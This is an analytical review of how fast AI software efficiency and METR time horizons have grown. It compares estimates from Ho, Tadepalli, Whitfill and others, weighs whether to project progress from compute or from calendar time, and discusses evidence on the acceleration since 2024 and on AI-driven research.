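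Scher called it "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the outputs of the first model to reach it. These advantages don't necessarily help a developer trying to exceed the best existing model, so the efficiency gain could be 16x or 60x for catching up but much smaller at the capability frontier.

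### Equal compute, and Ho's overall guess

In an article for Epoch AI, Ho makes a simpler comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did substantially better on MMLU. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much compute the older software would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The result is an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year between the two releases.

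Matching the compute removes one source of error, but the result still depends on two models and one old test. It is also an average over five years, so it is little help in judging whether efficiency gains have recently sped up or slowed down. Still, it shows that a gain of several times a year isn't just a product of complicated statistics.

After weighing the published estimates, Ho guessed that efficiency across all of training, including post-training, improves about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he said his best guess might change from one day to the next. An earlier round-up, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found rates of about 2.5x to 3.5x for perplexity, MMLU and GPQA's science questions, and gave 6.3x as its overall estimate. Ho's figure is higher partly because it includes post-training, which most of the data capture poorly.

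### Estimates from the second half of 2026

There is very little new evidence from later in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work on the subject, has several entries after Ho's article, but none has a new yearly rate in its title.

In October 2026 Tadepalli combined four older estimates to get a gain of about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Half the weight went to a study of inference prices, in which the compute needed to run a model at a fixed GPQA score fell by 3.2x a year, adjusted for better hardware. The rest went to three estimates of training efficiency, one for language models (2.7x), one for image recognition (2.5x) and one that counts only gains independent of scale (1.1x).

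Tadepalli's result is lower than Ho's guess mainly because it concerns the compute needed to run models, not to train them. Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a company could run on a fixed stock of chips. The pooled data end in November 2025, so the estimate can't show whether software progress sped up in 2026.

Tadepalli also estimated that software accounted for 46% of growth in the time horizon and 52% of growth in the index, which is close agreement given the errors in both. Tadepalli then applied the 46%, estimated from 2019 to 2025, to the faster growth in horizons since 2023, but a share from one period doesn't carry over to another. If the elasticity and compute growth were the same in both periods, all of the extra growth would have to come from software. Its share would then be about 65%, which is within Tadepalli's range of 31% to 71%.

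In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could accelerate itself on fixed compute, knowing the efficiency gain exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

### What a different measure can fix

The estimated efficiency gain can depend on the measure because different measures test different skills. Mertens and colleagues estimated the gain that developers shared between their first and last release periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. It was 7.5x (roughly 3.5x a year) on MMLU-Pro and 11x (roughly 4.4x a year) on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Both estimates can be correct, because developers may have improved faster at mathematics than at general knowledge. Someone interested in one field should therefore use a measure of that field.

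The estimated gain also depends on which developers' models are included. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. It fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of their data, that is about 6x and 60x a year, respectively. Both estimates use the same benchmark, threshold and period, so replacing MMLU-Pro with the index or the time horizon wouldn't remove the difference. The analyst has to decide which developers' efficiency to measure and state that choice.

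Differences between labs cause a subtler bias. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs already know how good their algorithms are when they choose how much data and compute to use. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, a fit attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the data and underestimates software progress. The fit overestimates software progress if better algorithms let a lab lead with less data.

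Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between log data and the quality of a lab's algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of each error depends on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume, but its direction follows from the mathematics.

One comparison hints that the estimated rate of progress may be too high. In controlled experiments, the part of prediction error that depends on data falls with the amount of data raised to a power of about 0.37, while the 2024 study found a power of about 0.04. The estimated rate is a yearly improvement divided by this power, so using 0.37 would make it about nine times smaller on a log scale, reducing 3x a year to 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways, and the 2024 study itself attributed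 the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating.

This problem affects the estimates from the index and the time horizon less directly, because both take their slopes from model families whose members share nearly the same software. It still affects them when they track the frontier over time. Suppose one lab's software is three times as efficient as another's, and neither improves. If the capability record passes from the less efficient lab to the more efficient one, the calculation shows a threefold gain. A better capability measure would only estimate this false gain more precisely. Whitfill proposes running experiments that vary compute or algorithms at random, or using an outside event that changed how much compute labs had without changing their algorithms.

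If efficiency grew 10x a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Ho doubts that changes in model design explain a gain that large, and thinks much of it came from better data. Developers have moved from training on largely unfiltered web pages to using heavily processed and often synthetic text designed for the tasks they want models to do. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue.

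Better data filtering counts as software progress under the usual definition, so it needs no correction. Synthetic text and distillation are harder to classify because the compute used by the larger model isn't counted. Changing the capability measure can't fix this, because the error is in the compute estimate. Ho isn't sure that data explains all of the progress, because studies that try to exclude distilled models still find that progress is fast.

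A different measure can partly fix the problem of training aimed at the tests. Ho and colleagues cite *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, for the concern that developers can raise benchmark scores without an equal gain in general capability. If developers do this more each year, the measure rises at fixed compute and the formula counts the rise as software progress.

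Their own check found capabilities 0.12 units higher on tests that leading developers report, which gives a rough idea of how much the estimate could change. At the mean slope, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of compute. If the gap had built up evenly over two years, removing it would lower Δb from 0.297 to 0.237 and the efficiency gain from 5.9x to 4.1x. If it had built up in one year, the gain for that year would be 2.9x. The gap wasn't statistically significant, so the true correction could be zero.

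Private tasks, newly written tests and tests that developers don't advertise leave less room for this kind of training. They can't remove it entirely, because a developer can train on tasks of the same type without seeing the test. Whether that inflates the estimate depends on how far the training carries over to other work. Ho thinks it carries over to some extent, so he lowers his estimate of software progress only slightly to account for it.

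## Projecting from compute or from calendar time

The capability frontier, measured by the index or by the log of METR's time horizon, rises roughly linearly with both release date and log training compute. Forecasters can extend either trend, and the choice matters only if compute stops growing at its past rate.

### Why past data fit both accounts

If the horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows 3.9x a year (the figures behind the 3.5x estimate of software progress), the log of the horizon rises by 1.19 a year and the log of compute by 1.35. An analyst can attribute the whole rise in the horizon to time, at 1.19 a year, to compute, at 0.88 per unit of log compute, or to a mixture, such as 0.5 a year plus 0.51 per unit of log compute. All three equations fit the past equally well, and another decade of growth at these rates would not favour any of them.

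Compute growth has varied a little from year to year, but individual compute figures are often wrong by a factor of three or more, which hides most of the information in those variations.

Model families separate the two inputs better, but they don't show whether software would have improved as fast with less compute for experiments. Forecasts depend heavily on this. The table gives the horizon's doubling time under three assumptions, using the elasticity of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen families.

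| Assumption | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons follow the calendar | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Software improves at its own pace, whatever happens to compute | 7 months | 9.4 months | 14.5 months |
| Software progress slows in proportion to compute growth | 7 months | 14 months | No lasting growth |

If compute growth halved, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 420, 170 or 70 hours in three years, depending on the assumption.

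### The argument from compute

Whitfill and colleagues argue for the assumption in the last row. They start from the premise that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

h = f(A × F)

Here F is training compute, A is accumulated software efficiency and f is any smooth function. The log of the horizon then grows γ times as fast as ln F + ln A, where γ is the elasticity.

Their next premise is that software progress depends on experiments, which need compute. They borrow an equation from the economics of research:

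dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, the growth rate of A would gradually fall towards zero. If E grows exponentially, the two effects come into balance, and

growth of ln A = (λ/β) × growth of ln E

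Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, half of any gap from this balanced rate closes within months.

They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute, R. Both then grow at the same rate as R, which gives

growth of ln h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of ln R

The last step uses the observation that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as did research compute, at least at OpenAI. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars to FLOP. If both growth rates are constant, γ must be constant too, so f is a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

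Two estimates of λ/β are consistent with each other. Whitfill and colleagues estimate software progress at 1.265 log units a year, and dividing that by compute growth of 1.35 gives a λ/β of 0.94. A separate study of OpenAI put it at about 0.95. The agreement may be luck, because the 95% interval for software progress would allow a λ/β anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.7.

### What a compute slowdown would do

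Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which is close to one for OpenAI. They took OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate.

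On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. A 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend over calendar time continued. An 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than it would on that trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown.

When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity fall as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven, because each doubling of the horizon then takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, just as compute growth slows.

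Ho and colleagues project the index over calendar time rather than compute. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach about 4.4 on their original scale by October 2028. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warn that this forecast could be too high if compute growth slows, or too low if AI systems help with research.

Horizons measured since then can't yet show which approach is better, because projected compute doesn't slow until 2028. But they have grown faster than the trend both approaches start from. According to Cotra, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November 2026, Faisal was reporting a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra.

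If a work week is 40 hours and a work month is 167 hours, a one-month horizon is two doublings away. It would arrive in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in mid-2027 at the recent rate of 3.6 months. Both dates fall before most of the projected slowdown, so 2033 now looks far too late for this milestone. A slowdown could still delay later milestones by years.

### Testing the premises

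The premise that horizons depend only on effective compute leaves out the compute a model uses on each task. Longer reasoning can raise the horizon without more research compute, so horizons could keep growing for a while after growth in research compute slowed. The premise also treats A and F as separate factors. If some new methods only help in larger training runs, as experiments on model design suggest, slower growth in training compute would also reduce the benefit from better software.

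The assumption of constant shares matters more than it seems to. Whitfill and colleagues derive the error from dropping it, which in their units is

(s_E − (λ/β) × s_F) × (growth of ln F − growth of ln E)

where s_E and s_F are the shares of research compute that go to experiments and training. The error vanishes if either bracket is zero, and they find both conditions plausible. But in their own analysis of curvature, they assume that training takes only a tenth of the total. With λ/β at 0.95, the first bracket is then about 0.8, so the error is small only if training and experimental compute grow at nearly the same rate.

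That may not have happened recently. Ho's February 2026 article noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If training compute had stopped growing while experimental compute kept growing at its old rate, the theory would predict that horizon growth fell by about half, but it was faster than the long-run trend. The recorded figures may have missed a lot of compute used for reinforcement learning, or software may have improved for reasons other than more experimental compute.

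The derivation also requires the horizon and compute to have grown at constant rates over the whole period, but horizons have grown faster since 2024. If compute growth didn't speed up as well, the ratio of the two growth rates changed, and γ × (1 + λ/β) wasn't constant.

### AI systems that do research

The most questionable premise is that only experimental compute limits software progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more compute. They intend their forecast to hold only until such a process starts, if it ever does.

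They checked what would happen if software progress also depended on human researchers. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. They used an estimate that gives labour about two thirds of the weight and compute one third. With those weights, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human labour hardly changes the forecast.

AI labour could change it much more. If total research labour, including the work of AI systems, grew tenfold a year instead of 1.6x, the log horizon would grow about 56% faster under the same formula, with compute growing 3.9x a year. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by only 27%.

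Some evidence suggests that AI labour already has a large effect. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, though *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

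Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour such a speed-up would need. Effective compute grows through both better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total growth rate requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that it now takes about ten times as much, because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

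Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the finding rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck. Progress roughly doubled when labour growth accelerated, even though compute growth didn't. Whitfill and colleagues' theory would have predicted no such change. Davidson thinks compute may still become a bottleneck later, and that some algorithms may need ever larger training runs to be useful.

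The data may contain a jump as well as a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could be read as a single jump, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Even a 1.63x speed-up without faster compute growth would conflict with strict proportionality. The public data can't establish that AI research labour caused the speed-up.

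### The case for extrapolating on time

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It fits METR's time horizons against effective compute. A commenter replied that a straight line against calendar time would predict better until AI can automate coding, unless investment collapses.

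The commenter's main evidence was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Up to 2010, the number of transistors followed calendar time slightly more closely than it followed cumulative investment. It followed annual revenue and investment much less closely, even with a three-year lag. So a forecaster in 1990 who carefully modelled spending on semiconductors might have done worse than one who just extended the past trend over time. After 2010, cumulative investment would probably have been the better predictor, but the commenter suspected that this was because companies invested less as Moore's law failed.

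The project answered that a moderate change in investment should bend the trend if a massive one would break it. The commenter suggested that much progress is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, and that extra money can't speed this up much. Some things also get easier over time while others get harder, and these effects roughly cancel unless one is very large.

Another commenter objected to comparing time horizons with Moore's law. Moore's law partly reflects manufacturers getting better at making chips as they make more of them. Time horizons depend more directly on the amount of compute and data that go into a model, so it is more natural to plot them against those inputs.

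The project's answer is hard to reject for large changes in compute, because training compute clearly raises horizons within a model family. For small changes, a trend line against time may still be good enough. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, 10% slower compute growth would lengthen the doubling time on METR's original suite from 196 days to 218, which is still within its confidence interval of 162 to 223. The history of chips is weak support for ignoring large changes, because investment in chips also grew for decades, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time, as with compute in the AI data.

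A trend against time also doesn't show when it will end. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR didn't adopt an S-curve because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

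### The acceleration in 2024

Both measures rose faster from 2024, which is a problem both for fitting a single straight line against time and for the compute account. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the index scores of models that set capability records. The best-fitting bend was in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. METR had found a possible similar change in time horizons, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, a factor of 1.75.

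It is less clear from METR's data when progress sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, most of the change came in 2025.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated AI capabilities that grew steadily and then sped up, while benchmark difficulties rose at a constant rate. From this simulation they generated noisy scores for many models and benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, as they do with real data, and fitted a line with one bend. They counted a detection if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by more than a set ratio.

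With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in speed within two or three months. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

The method also falsely detected accelerations in 38% of the steady-growth histories that Ho and colleagues generated, on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of a real one by only 2.6. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study, rather than as proof. The speed-up of 1.95 in the real data was also just below the threshold of two they had set.

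Later data make the case much stronger. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to several measures, including the index and METR's log horizons. It fitted each curve to early models, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. For both the index and the log horizons, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

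This result also held when Epoch AI chose the data differently, such as by using only the main numbered releases from three leading developers. But several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether growth changed once or is still speeding up.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks probably doesn't explain the faster growth in METR's published horizons, because it barely affects them. The Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up, and it uses a different set of tests. However, METR's larger task suite made recent growth look somewhat faster than the original suite had.

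### What caused it

Reasoning models are the most obvious explanation for the bend that Ho and colleagues found, although OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the bend. The gap is weak evidence against this explanation because the fitted line can bend but not jump. If capabilities jumped suddenly in September, the best-fitting line would steepen before then.

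Letting models reason for longer could produce a jump, after which growth would return to its old rate. The steeper line for reasoning models suggests that something else also improved, or that developers kept increasing the amount of reasoning.

The growth of reinforcement learning could explain a steeper trend that lasts a few years. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, increasing that part tenfold adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase adds 83%, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. Capabilities could grow quickly while reinforcement learning used little compute, then more slowly once it took up a large share. Some analysts expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 does not yet reflect it.

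Evidence from 2025 suggests that extra reinforcement learning compute was not enough on its own to produce very large gains. ryan_greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did scale it up, and several also trained models much larger than GPT-4. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps, and METR initially estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

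Better software is harder to test as a separate explanation. If the compute slope and compute growth are both constant, the bend in the index implies that the efficiency gain rose from 1.6x to 12x a year. But that figure also includes longer reasoning and any reinforcement learning compute missing from the records. AI-driven research probably contributed little to the original change in 2024, since METR's comparison finds a large effect only after October 2025.

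Capability growth from reinforcement learning compute would be vulnerable to a compute slowdown, while growth from better methods might continue if AI systems can find those methods with few large experiments. Analysts could begin to separate the two causes if developers published how much compute they spent on reinforcement learning for each model since 2024.
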